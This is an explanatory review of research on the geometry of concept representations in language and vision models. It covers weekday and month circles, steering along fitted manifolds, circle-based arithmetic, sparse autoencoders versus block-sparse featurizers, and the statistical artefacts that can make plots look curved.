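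Word co-occurrence may also explain the parallelograms behind word analogies. If the words that appear near "king" and "queen" differ in the same way as those near "man" and "woman", then the step from "king" to "queen" equals the step from "man" to "woman", and the four words form a parallelogram. Karkada and colleagues note that such analogies also persist when every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", is removed.

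### When does a shape copy its concept?

Points can appear in the right order on a curve even if the distances between them are wrong. Modell and colleagues prove a theorem about when the distances are right too. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as years and the number of years separating them. The set must be closed and bounded, and the theorem makes two assumptions:

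- **Continuous correspondence:** Each value of the concept has its own direction in the model's space, and small changes in value produce small changes in direction.
- **Local similarity:** For values close together, the cosine similarity of their directions depends only on the distance d between the values. It equals g(d²) for some smooth function g that decreases at zero.

The theorem says that any path through the concept's values has a matching path on the manifold, with

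length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept

where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. To see why, take two directions represented by vectors of length 1. The squared distance between them is 2 − 2g(d²). Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, so for small d this is about −2g′(0) · d². Each small step in the concept therefore becomes a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long on the manifold, and adding up the steps gives the formula. For example, if similarity falls as 1 − 0.005d² for years d apart, a decade is 10 × √0.01 = 1 unit long on the curve. The curve may still bend, so the theorem applies to distances along it and not to straight lines through the surrounding space.

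Modell and colleagues estimated distances along their manifolds and compared them with simple models of each concept. The correlation was 0.97 for dates on a yearly cycle, but the match was weak for colours on a circle of hues. For years in GPT-2, a linear scale fitted badly, but a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, when GPT-2 was released, gave a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the gap between 1989 and 1999 is more than four times as long as the gap between 1900 and 1910.

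Modell and colleagues introduced the logarithmic scale after the simpler one failed, so the close fit needs to be confirmed on other models. The fit also suggests that translation symmetry is only approximate for years, because exact symmetry would make every decade equally long in the representation.

### Is the weekday circle continuous?

The theorem gives paths between a concept's values only if those values form a continuous range. The season calculation produces only four points, and the circle is a line we draw through them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) investigated whether anything lies between the points on the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Their main results are for Llama.

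The gaps between days may represent times of day, with late Monday on the way to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had found shifts of this kind and taken them as evidence of continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found them too, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation between hours was at right angles to the plane of the circle.

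The gaps could also represent uncertainty about the day. Gupta and colleagues tested sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved along one day's line towards the centre of the circle, rather than around the edge towards the other day. At equal odds, their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the day was certain.

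The final check used 49,678 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. The activations for a single day were scattered by about 0.65 of the circle's radius. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six, all seven points usually moved together. After they subtracted this shared movement, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, leaving seven separate clusters. Experiments that push activations around the circle also suggest seven separate states.

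Weekdays have seven separate values, so this result may not apply to colours or other concepts that vary continuously. But it means fitting a smooth curve through a model's activations isn't enough to show that every point on the curve has a meaning.

The cleanest shapes so far mostly belong to concepts with few values and an obvious order or cycle, such as seven days, twelve months or a hundred years, so researchers know in advance what the shapes should look like. None of these studies reports a comparably clear shape for a concept like justice. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reasonable guess about the distances within a concept, which would be hard to make for emotions. To get a good match for their text embeddings, they also had to keep only the first few principal components, and they saw clear structure in the ones they discarded.

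### Do different models share a geometry?

If shapes come largely from patterns in text, models that learn from similar text should develop similar shapes. Hu and colleagues compared 23 language models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They put about 300 words into the same prompts and calculated how similar each model's activations were for every pair of words. They then compared these similarities across models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two arrangements match after rotation and uniform scaling, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Between layers at the same relative depth, CKA stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models.

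Agreement was much lower when Hu and colleagues scrambled the words of the prompts or compared language models with static word vectors, which suggests that the models share more than simple word co-occurrence. But the study used only English words, and the models were trained on text that probably overlaps, so it can't show that any capable system would develop the same geometry. A high CKA also doesn't mean that the words form a recognisable shape.

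Maiorca reports that even brain scans of different people who experienced the same stimuli have structures that researchers can align.

Hu and colleagues also measured how activations move when the prompt changes, for example from asking about a concept in general to asking about its sensory properties. Different words moved in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. A direction labeled using one kind of prompt may therefore describe the same concept less well in another. The movements were also partly shared across models. Using the relationships between movements in Qwen2.5-7B, Hu and colleagues could predict better than chance how held-out words would move in three other models. Agreement with the strongest model tested, measured by CKA, was higher for more capable models and had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on a general knowledge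 test.

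## Do models compute with these shapes?

To find out whether a model uses a shape such as a circle, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes in the way the shape implies. A plot alone isn't enough evidence, because plotting methods can bend straight arrangements into curves. Controls can rule out many of these artefacts, but even a curve that exists in the activations may have no effect on the model's answers.

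### How plots produce arches and waves

The usual plotting methods tend to draw ordered items as an arch. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) used multidimensional scaling to map 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often each pair disagreed over 669 votes in 2005. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

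Their explanation requires only that members lie on a straight line from left to right and that large distances level off. They replaced each disagreement rate d with 1 − e^(−d), because small distances are more reliable than large ones. For three members at 0, 0.5 and 1 on the political scale, neighbours are then 0.39 apart and the two extremes are 0.63 apart. On a straight line the extremes would be 0.79 apart, so the distance formula forces the map to bend at the middle member, although the order of members along the resulting horseshoe is real.

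Even a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction from the last point, looks smooth after PCA. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that in many dimensions, the position of step t out of n on component k is proportional to

cos(πkt/n)

The first component is therefore half a cosine wave and the second is a full one. If we ignore their different scales and call the first x, the second is 2x² − 1, so plotting one against the other gives a parabolic arch, even though the walk has no pattern. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

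Neuroscientists call a related problem "phantom oscillations". In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) describe work by Shinn in which PCA found waves in signals that were merely smooth and shifted in time. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), such waves can be recognised because each component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more of the variation.

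The waves that Karkada and colleagues derived from word statistics have much the same pattern. These waves describe the actual dot products between word vectors, so the shape is more than a plotting effect. But any concept whose neighbouring values occur in similar contexts should produce such curves and ripples, so a curve is weak evidence about what a model does with the concept.

A closed ring is harder to dismiss than an arch, because the ends of an arch stay apart. *Context Is King* (2026) used prompts to impose scrambled orders on days, months and other cycles. The activations followed the new order and kept almost nothing of the usual one. In Gemma-31B, the two ends met only when the model was told that the order wrapped around. For cycles of twelve items, none of 2,000 random comparisons matched the imposed order as well as the activations did.

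An untrained network is another control because it has the same design as the trained network but has learned nothing. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) looked for "dials" in networks that model fluids, meaning directions that change one property of the flow when someone moves along them. The untrained network had none. By one of the study's criteria, only three of five trained networks had both dials it looked for.

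Researchers also need to check individual activations, because many of these plots show only averages. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that averages can lie along a curve even if the individual activations are widely scattered or fall into several clusters.

### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether the weekday loop in Llama 3.1 8B affects its answers. They compared a curve through the model's activations with a curve through its outputs:

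1. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at layer 28, along with the probability of each day as the answer.
2. They used PCA to reduce the activations to 64 dimensions, then averaged those for questions with the same answer. This gave one point per day.
3. They fitted a smooth curve through the seven points.
4. They did the same for the output probabilities, after taking square roots so that ordinary distance measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.
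5. They measured the distance between each pair of days along both curves.

The outputs also form a loop, because a model that answers "Monday" gives more of the remaining probability to Sunday and Tuesday than to Thursday. The table shows how strongly distances between activations correlated with distances along the output curve.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
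| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Some of this agreement comes from the method. Both curves pass through the same items in the same order, so the distance between two items along either curve grows with the number of items between them. These distances would correlate strongly even if the individual steps didn't match. The low values for straight lines mainly show that the activation curves bend a lot.

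Steering provides more direct evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues chose two days and replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points on a route between them. They did this for a route along the curve and for a straight line, as in the usual method of adding a steering vector.

To see why the routes differ, suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The curved route from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight route cuts across the circle, and its midpoint is 0.22 from the centre and about 0.8 from Tuesday and Wednesday, the nearest days. In a real model the points spread over more than two dimensions, so a mixture of Monday and Thursday may contain even less of what sets Tuesday and Wednesday apart from the other days.

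Wurgaft and colleagues report that the most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curved route, while probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight one. Near the middle of the straight route, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of these researchers work, calls such effects "noisy" and "off-target".

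They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and having an algorithm search for activations that would produce it. The table gives the results of both tests. The first two columns measure how far the outputs strayed from the output curve, so lower is better. The last two show how well the path found by the search and a straight line each matched the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

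| Task | Straying, curved route | Straying, straight route | Match, reverse search | Match, straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved route passes through the average activation for Tuesday, and inserting that activation should make "Tuesday" likely whatever the route's shape, so the route's success is less surprising than it seems. A path of short straight lines between the same averages would have been a fairer comparison than a single line across the circle. The reverse search is stronger evidence because it worked backwards from the outputs.

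Activations inside the circle may also be normal for the model in other contexts. Gupta and colleagues found that activations moved towards the centre when a sentence left the day uncertain, whereas every question in the steering test had one right answer.

The loop itself seems robust, since *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026) reproduced it in Gemma-2-2b. Wurgaft and colleagues found a surface that Llama could only have learned from the prompt. They assigned arbitrary words to a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with a long random walk over it. Steering along one dimension of the fitted surface moved the predicted position up or down the grid with little sideways movement, and steering along the other moved it sideways.

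### A car and a bell curve

In the same study, Wurgaft and colleagues tested a small world model that predicts the next image in mountain car, a standard task in which a car must build up momentum to escape a valley. The model's encoder converts each image into a vector of 64 numbers. They averaged these vectors within each range of car positions and fitted a curve through the averages.

When the activation moved along the curve, the predicted images showed the car travelling smoothly up the hill. When it moved in a straight line, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes "voids" between parts of the curve, where the images become garbled. Some straight lines also cross another part of the curve, and the car then appears at the position which that part represents.

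Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99, while straight-line distances between activations correlated with them at only 0.06. The encoder gives similar activations to the wall at one end of the track and the goal near the other, so the two are close in a straight line despite being far apart on the track. The images are more convincing than the 0.99 correlation, which is not independent evidence because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from the activations themselves, based on how close each one was to the average for each position.

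In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of numbers drawn from a bell curve whose mean and standard deviation it had to infer (for example, 500 and 100). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that bell curve. Sarfati and colleagues call the inferred distribution a belief. The model's activations traced one curve as the researchers varied the mean, and another, at right angles to the first, as they varied the standard deviation.

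When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly. Its predictions also became more spread out, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A linear probe that separated a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked less well further along the curve, so no single direction captured the whole range.

Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 produced outputs centred on 500, but they were much too spread out. An equal mixture of the two bell curves gives an idea of why. Its mean is 500, but its standard deviation is √(100² + 200²), or about 224, instead of 100. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100, a difference that checking only the mean would have missed.

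### Numbers on circles

In these experiments, researchers moved activations along a curve. Some networks also transform curves as part of a calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model from 2024, uses a curve to represent the number of characters so far in a line of text, and twists the curve to detect the end of the line.

A simplified example shows how twisting could help. Suppose character counts and line widths lie on matching circles, with 2 degrees per character. If the network turns the circle of counts forward by 10 degrees, a count of 75 lines up with a width of 80. The dot product of the two vectors is then largest when five characters are left, so the network can detect that the end of the line is near without subtracting one number from the other. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues note in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) that Gurnee and colleagues tested the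 curve with interventions in 2025.

Networks can also add numbers by combining angles on circles, a method known as the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B every addition problem with numbers from 0 to 99, according to IAIFI, a US institute for physics and AI. The models represented each number as a point on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line that tracks the number's size. They appeared to add these numbers with the Clock algorithm. On a circle with ten positions, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. These angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14.

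IAIFI describes the process as fully verified by interventions, but there is a competing account in which individual neurons apply rules of thumb.

### Adding months without the month circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Llama also represents the months in a circle, so it could in principle move halfway around the circle instead.

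Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to layer 18 at the last token of the question. A probe could detect the month circle at the word "August", but it couldn't reliably detect a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The model had therefore combined the two inputs before the answer's circle appeared.

They confirmed this by moving parts of activations between prompts. When they inserted the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Inserting the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14 or, oddly, 114. Across all such month questions, transfers into addition problems worked more than 60% of the time and never produced a month. When the model had named the wrong month, the transfer still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its errors came from converting the sum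 back into a month.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains how the model represents these numbers on several circles at once. Each circle records the remainder after division by a different number:

| Circle | August (8) | Six | Sum on the circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder after dividing by 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Remainder after dividing by 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
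| Remainder after dividing by 100 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The largest circle alone could identify the answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. The smallest circle separates them by putting odd and even numbers on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that track odd and even sums, the model assigned less probability to the correct answer and more to its neighbours.

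About 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18, 28 in all, perform most of this computation. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. This test shows that the model depends on these neurons in normal operation, whereas steering shows only that the output responds to a change researchers made.

The steering evidence for the circles is weaker than the evidence from the transfers between prompts and the neuron tests. Moving the activation to a new position on the number circles changed the month as predicted, but Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. They suggest that the circles alone may not fully override later processing. Goodfire concludes that "the proof is in the steering", though it acknowledges in a footnote that the account is "compelling,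 but incomplete".

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) adds some support. Further training on month questions sharpened the circles that fit ordinary decimal numbers, such as the circles for 2, 5 and 10, but not circles of other sizes.

In the weekday steering experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28, when the circle for the answer had already appeared at the last token. Moving along that circle changes which day the model names, but the addition took place ten layers earlier, on different circles. An auditor could find the weekday circle, confirm that it affects the answer, and still be wrong about how the model calculates it.

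### Shapes that belong to another concept

An intervention can also succeed when researchers are wrong about what a shape represents. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit comes from 3 × 7 = 21. A researcher might think a curve represents the last digit of the answer when it represents this intermediate product. Changing the curve would still change the answer.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues tested for this in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had used, on addition and multiplication with numbers from 0 to 99. A case in their study is one combination of model, task, layer, quantity and way of preparing the activations. They separated four claims that researchers often treat as one:

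| Claim | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The quantity is decodable | Average activations differ between its values by more than chance | True in 89% of 1,620 cases |
| The activations form a particular shape | A named shape fits much better than a plain smooth curve | All 338 strongly supported comparisons chose a torus (doughnut) or a helix of changing width |
| The shape belongs to that quantity | The evidence for the shape gets stronger after removal of related quantities | True in 19% of 1,330 cases |
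| The output depends on the shape | Changing the shape's directions is compared with changing random ones | The shape's directions kept about 61% of the effect of changing everything the probe used |

Only 46 of the 1,330 cases, about 3.5%, passed all four tests. Shapes that belonged to the named quantity affected the output about as often as shapes inherited from a related quantity, so causal tests can't establish what a shape represents.

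The count of 46 is strict. A case had to pass a threshold at every stage, and a shape counted as inherited if removing the related quantities made no difference to the evidence. The last digit of a product is determined by the product of the two last digits, so the method should classify its shape as inherited even if the model uses it. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues examined only the final token and only correctly answered problems, so they could have missed quantities that the models handle elsewhere.

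### Known answers and small models

Researchers know the answers to all these tasks in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues used the correct answers to group activations and the order of the days to draw the curve. They acknowledge that they haven't tested concepts such as refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, where a model's output doesn't name the concept directly. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* proposes, as future work, using such curves to detect whether a model represents that someone is testing it.

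The choice of curve could also introduce error. Wurgaft and colleagues cite earlier work showing that causal tests become uninformative if researchers can use arbitrarily complex descriptions of the activations. Fitting curves to naturally occurring activations limits this freedom but doesn't remove it, because several curves can pass through the same seven averages and differ between them.

Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the language models in the main intervention experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, and the mountain-car network is far smaller. Several of the studies also come largely from one company, Goodfire. Feucht and colleagues caution that their addition mechanism may not exist outside Llama 3.1 8B. They also haven't tested questions that count backwards or worked out how the model turns 14 into February.

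## Which methods recover a shape from a network's activations?

To plot weekdays, months and car positions, researchers started with a concept, collected activations for each of its values, and then looked for a shape. This procedure can't find a shape nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid this limitation because they break activations into parts without a list of concepts. But each part is a single direction, so an SAE can split a curve into pieces that are hard to recognise.

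### Why straight directions fit a curve badly

Suppose the values of a concept lie on a circle of radius 1. An SAE could describe the whole circle with two perpendicular directions as axes. Most SAEs can only add positive amounts of a direction, but a fixed offset solves this by moving the starting point below and to the left of the circle.

Describing a circle with two directions uses both at almost every point, but SAE training limits how many directions can be active at once. An SAE can activate just one at a time by giving each stretch of the circle its own direction. With n evenly spaced directions, the largest error is then sin(180°/n), which is 0.43 for seven directions and 0.09 for 36. Adding more directions reduces the error further, but no single direction represents the whole circle.

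A method can therefore reconstruct activations well and still produce an unreadable result. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with low error must preserve the geometry in some form, so what matters is whether it organises the geometry in a way people can interpret. Low error also doesn't identify a single correct dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method that aims only at reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

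### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold. The activation for "a hot Monday" might be a point on a temperature curve plus a point on the weekday circle. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one of these shapes:

- **Capture:** A small, fixed group of features serves as axes for the whole shape. A circle needs two features and a helix needs three, although a single number is enough to give a position on either.
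- **Shattering:** Each feature covers its own stretch of the shape, and features for different stretches almost never fire together.
- **Dilution:** Several features fire at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the shape. The total number of features is much larger than the number of dimensions.

They also prove a theorem about when capture is possible, based on the dictionary's coherence, which is the largest absolute dot product between any two of its features after each is scaled to length 1. Suppose a shape lies in k dimensions, and k of the features span exactly those dimensions. If the coherence is below 1/(2k − 1) and the reconstruction error is small, those k features alone can reconstruct the whole shape with a similarly small error. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so any two features must be at least 71 degrees apart. For a shape in three dimensions,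 the limit is 1/5, or about 78 degrees.

The theorem assumes that the right k features are already in the dictionary, so it doesn't show that training will find them. It also applies to an idealised procedure for choosing the active features, not to the encoder that an SAE learns. A dictionary that covers a circle with seven directions fails the condition, because neighbouring directions are only 51 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.62.

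To test these ideas, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data from 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes in a space of 128 dimensions. They trained SAEs with 512 features and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once. The shapes were shattered when few features could be active, captured at intermediate numbers, and diluted when many could be active. Compact groups of features reconstructed the shapes best with about four active features, but the groups stood out most clearly with 8 to 16.

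Tests of five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B showed dilution. Reconstructions of a shape kept improving as features were added well beyond its number of dimensions. On the curve for years, some features responded to the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others responded to the decade. Individual features matched poorly between SAEs, but their joint activity on a given shape matched well, so the shapes were more stable than the features that represented them.

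### One sound pattern, 23 labels

Goodfire describes a curve in one language model that a reader of SAE features can miss. The curve arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" at the other end.

Goodfire lists 23 SAE features that reconstruct this curve, with automatically generated labels. One label is "Words beginning with 'Hor'", and others describe words starting with "Mor", the word "correlation", human evolutionary history and the boundaries between tags in web code. None mentions rhyme. Someone who read the whole list might notice how often "or" appears, but the labels don't show that the model orders the words by sound. Even with more accurate labels, no description of a single feature would show this order.

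### Grouping features by joint firing

Grouping features by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, could separate features that belong to the same shape. In an example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of a temperature curve. These two features may point in quite different directions.

Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they fire. They record each feature i as on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

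p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j tend to fire together, after allowing for all the other features. If there are only two features and both h values are zero, the features are e^(2J) times as likely to agree (both fire or neither does) as to disagree. When J is 1, they are about 7.4 times as likely to agree as to disagree, and when J is −1, they are about 7.4 times as likely to disagree as to agree.

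Features that cover different parts of one curve rarely fire together, so their couplings can be negative. The method therefore groups features by the strength of their couplings, regardless of sign. It then checks that each group's activity occupies only a few dimensions, as expected if the group represents a single shape.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this procedure recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a shape nobody was looking for, which represents the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

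The evidence that this is the best way to group features is limited. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of relatedness on nine features, three for each of three known concepts. The Ising couplings separated the concepts cleanly, but so did the simpler measure of how often one feature fires when another does. Features that respond to several concepts also blur the groups. Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround until someone develops a method that looks for shapes directly.

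### Switching on several directions together

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method, the block-sparse featurizer. Its dictionary consists of blocks, small groups of directions that switch on or off together. For each activation, the featurizer calculates coordinates for every block, keeps the blocks whose coordinates have the greatest length, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if three blocks have coordinates (3, 4), (0, −2) and (1, 1), their lengths are 5, 2 and 1.4, so a featurizer limited to two active blocks keeps the first two. An ordinary SAE is the special case in which each block has one direction (*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, 2026).

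A block's length shows how strongly its concept is present, and its coordinates show where the activation lies on the concept's shape. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating them changes neither the length nor the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues use PCA to choose more useful axes, but someone still has to work out what they mean.

Three versions of the block-sparse featurizer were tested on artificial sums of 128 shapes, half of them straight lines. The score was how well the best-matching block reconstructed each shape. The block-sparse featurizers had an R² between 0.93 and 0.97, while an SAE had about 0.53, even though it could use as many directions as the shape required.

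MFA, another method that represents concepts with several dimensions, scored only 0.38. It assumes that each activation belongs to one region, and averages several regions when the assignment is uncertain. If one concept contributes (1, 0) and another (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1), but any average of the two points lies on the line between them. When Fel and colleagues added the contributions from MFA's regions instead of averaging them, its score rose to 0.88.

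These artificial data exactly fit the assumptions behind block-sparse featurizers. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports a similar test from outside the original team. Block-sparse featurizers and SAEs both scored lower in that test, but the gap between them was about the same. The paper also tests two methods other than the Ising model for grouping the SAE's features after training. The table gives the average R² for recovering a concept.

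| Method | Concepts occur independently | Some concepts tend to occur together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, first grouping method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, second grouping method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping closed much of the gap when concepts occurred independently, but it was less reliable when some concepts tended to occur together, probably because it treated them as parts of one shape.

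Jerpelea and Ananthram found that blocks can also break up shapes. Some shapes were split between two blocks that each covered different dimensions, even when there were exactly as many blocks as concepts. When they allowed only the stronger of the overlapping blocks to fire, the share of well-recovered shapes rose from 77% to 90%. In brief tests on two real vision models, most concepts were still split, and they had to switch off several blocks at once to see an effect.

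### What blocks find in vision models

Nobody knows the correct shapes in a real network, and larger blocks always improve reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore compared methods by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. These bits encode which parts of the dictionary are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself.

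Blocks save the most bits on the first item, identifying what is active. Specifying which 8 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, specifying the same 24 directions individually from 12,288 takes about 247 bits. But the block code is less flexible, so it could lose this saving if it needed more bits to correct its errors.

On DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, the description was shorter with blocks than with an SAE. In the version of the method that Fel and colleagues used most, it was shortest with two to four directions per block. Blocks were also better than SAE features at detecting individual image categories. A shorter description isn't necessarily easier to understand, but some blocks had a clear internal order. For example, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, shows a block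 for arches whose coordinates change smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the top.

A more controlled test used computer-generated objects under a moving sun. One block's activity closely followed the amount of light on the object. The researchers had searched for blocks that responded to the lighting, so a good match on these images was partly guaranteed. But the match held across different objects, which suggests that the block represents light rather than a particular shape.

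Fel and colleagues also trained a block-sparse featurizer on Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text. Setting a block for pretzels to different points produced pretzels with different twists. Similar experiments followed the curved surface inside a block to vary hats and cups of coffee. Neighbouring points gave similar images, but the two axes of the resulting grids had no clear meaning. They argue that single SAE directions can't follow such surfaces, though their evidence from this model is example images rather than a measured comparison.

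### How many dimensions does a concept have?

Fel and colleagues conclude that most visual concepts in DINOv3 use two to four dimensions. When they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block still used about three. Their measure, stable rank, is 1 if all of a block's variation lies along a line, and 16 if it is spread equally across 16 directions.

The number depends on the measure. Another measure in the same study gives more weight to weaker dimensions, and by that measure, two of the three versions used about 10 of the 16. The number also depends on whether each block corresponds to one concept. In their artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found three-dimensional blocks that had each absorbed up to three separate straight concepts, and such a block would appear to contain one three-dimensional concept. Splitting a concept across blocks causes the opposite error, because each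 block then contains only some of the concept's dimensions.

Researchers choose the block size and the number of active blocks before training, and both choices affect what they find. A block with three directions can't hold a four-dimensional shape. When Jerpelea and Ananthram allowed eight active blocks for data that contained four concepts at a time, every concept was split. They also mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions so that each concept could have a block of the right size, but training didn't assign the concepts to the right blocks. A shape that keeps the same number of dimensions under several settings is therefore better evidence than one found under a single setting.

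### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has a well-known group of neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to curves within a narrow range of angles. SAE features fill some gaps between these ranges but also divide the angles into slices. Fel and colleagues found a single block that stays active as a curve turns through all 360 degrees.

As the curve turns, the block's coordinates trace a closed loop, which the researchers broke down into waves called harmonics. The first harmonic repeats once per full turn and accounts for 59% of the variation. The second repeats every 180 degrees and accounts for 18%, and the third repeats every 120 degrees and accounts for 12%. The second harmonic could explain why some neurons respond equally to a curve and the same curve turned upside down.

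Any closed loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so Fel and colleagues checked whether noise could produce the higher ones. When they added random noise to a first harmonic, the second and third each accounted for only about 0.04% of the variation, so the higher harmonics in the network are not noise. Fel, Kowal and Byun interpret them as symmetries that the network has learned. But as in the example of the months, such waves appear whenever similarity depends only on the distance between two values on a cycle, so a smooth code for angle could produce them without representing each symmetry separately.

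### Separating straight parts from curved ones

*How to track your tangent space* proposes a method that needs no dictionary and instead uses the tangent space at an activation, which is the set of directions in which the activation could move slightly while staying among the network's normal activations. If a concept is represented as a straight direction from zero, strengthening the concept moves the activation further in that direction, so the direction is in the tangent space. If the concept is represented as a circle around zero, a small movement along the circle is at right angles to the line from the centre to the activation, so the direction of that line is outside the tangent space.

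Suppose an activation is (3, 0, 2). The first number is the strength of sweetness, and the other two give a position on a weekday circle centred on zero. Changing the sweetness moves the activation along the first axis, and changing the day moves it along the second. The part of the activation along these two axes is (3, 0, 0), which is the sweetness. The remainder, (0, 0, 2), is the position on the weekday circle.

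This separation assumes that different concepts lie nearly at right angles and that zero is a meaningful centre. A circle of radius 1 centred at (5, 0) has its highest point at (5, 1), where movement along the circle is horizontal. The method would then classify (5, 0) as straight, although the concept is a circle. The paper argues that zero is a natural choice because of how language models scale their activations, but describes the method as a heuristic.

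The tangent space also has to be estimated. One way is to calculate how small changes to the input would change the activation. Another is to apply PCA to similar activations from a stored collection. This collection must be large if the space has many dimensions.

The paper tested the method on a small network that adds numbers on a cycle of 53 and also copies a list of eight values. The network used circles for addition and straight directions for copying. With the first way of estimating the tangent space, keeping only the tangent part left copying almost perfect but reduced addition to chance. Keeping only the remainder preserved addition but badly damaged copying. This was an easy case because the circles were nearly perfect and the network had enough dimensions to keep everything separate.

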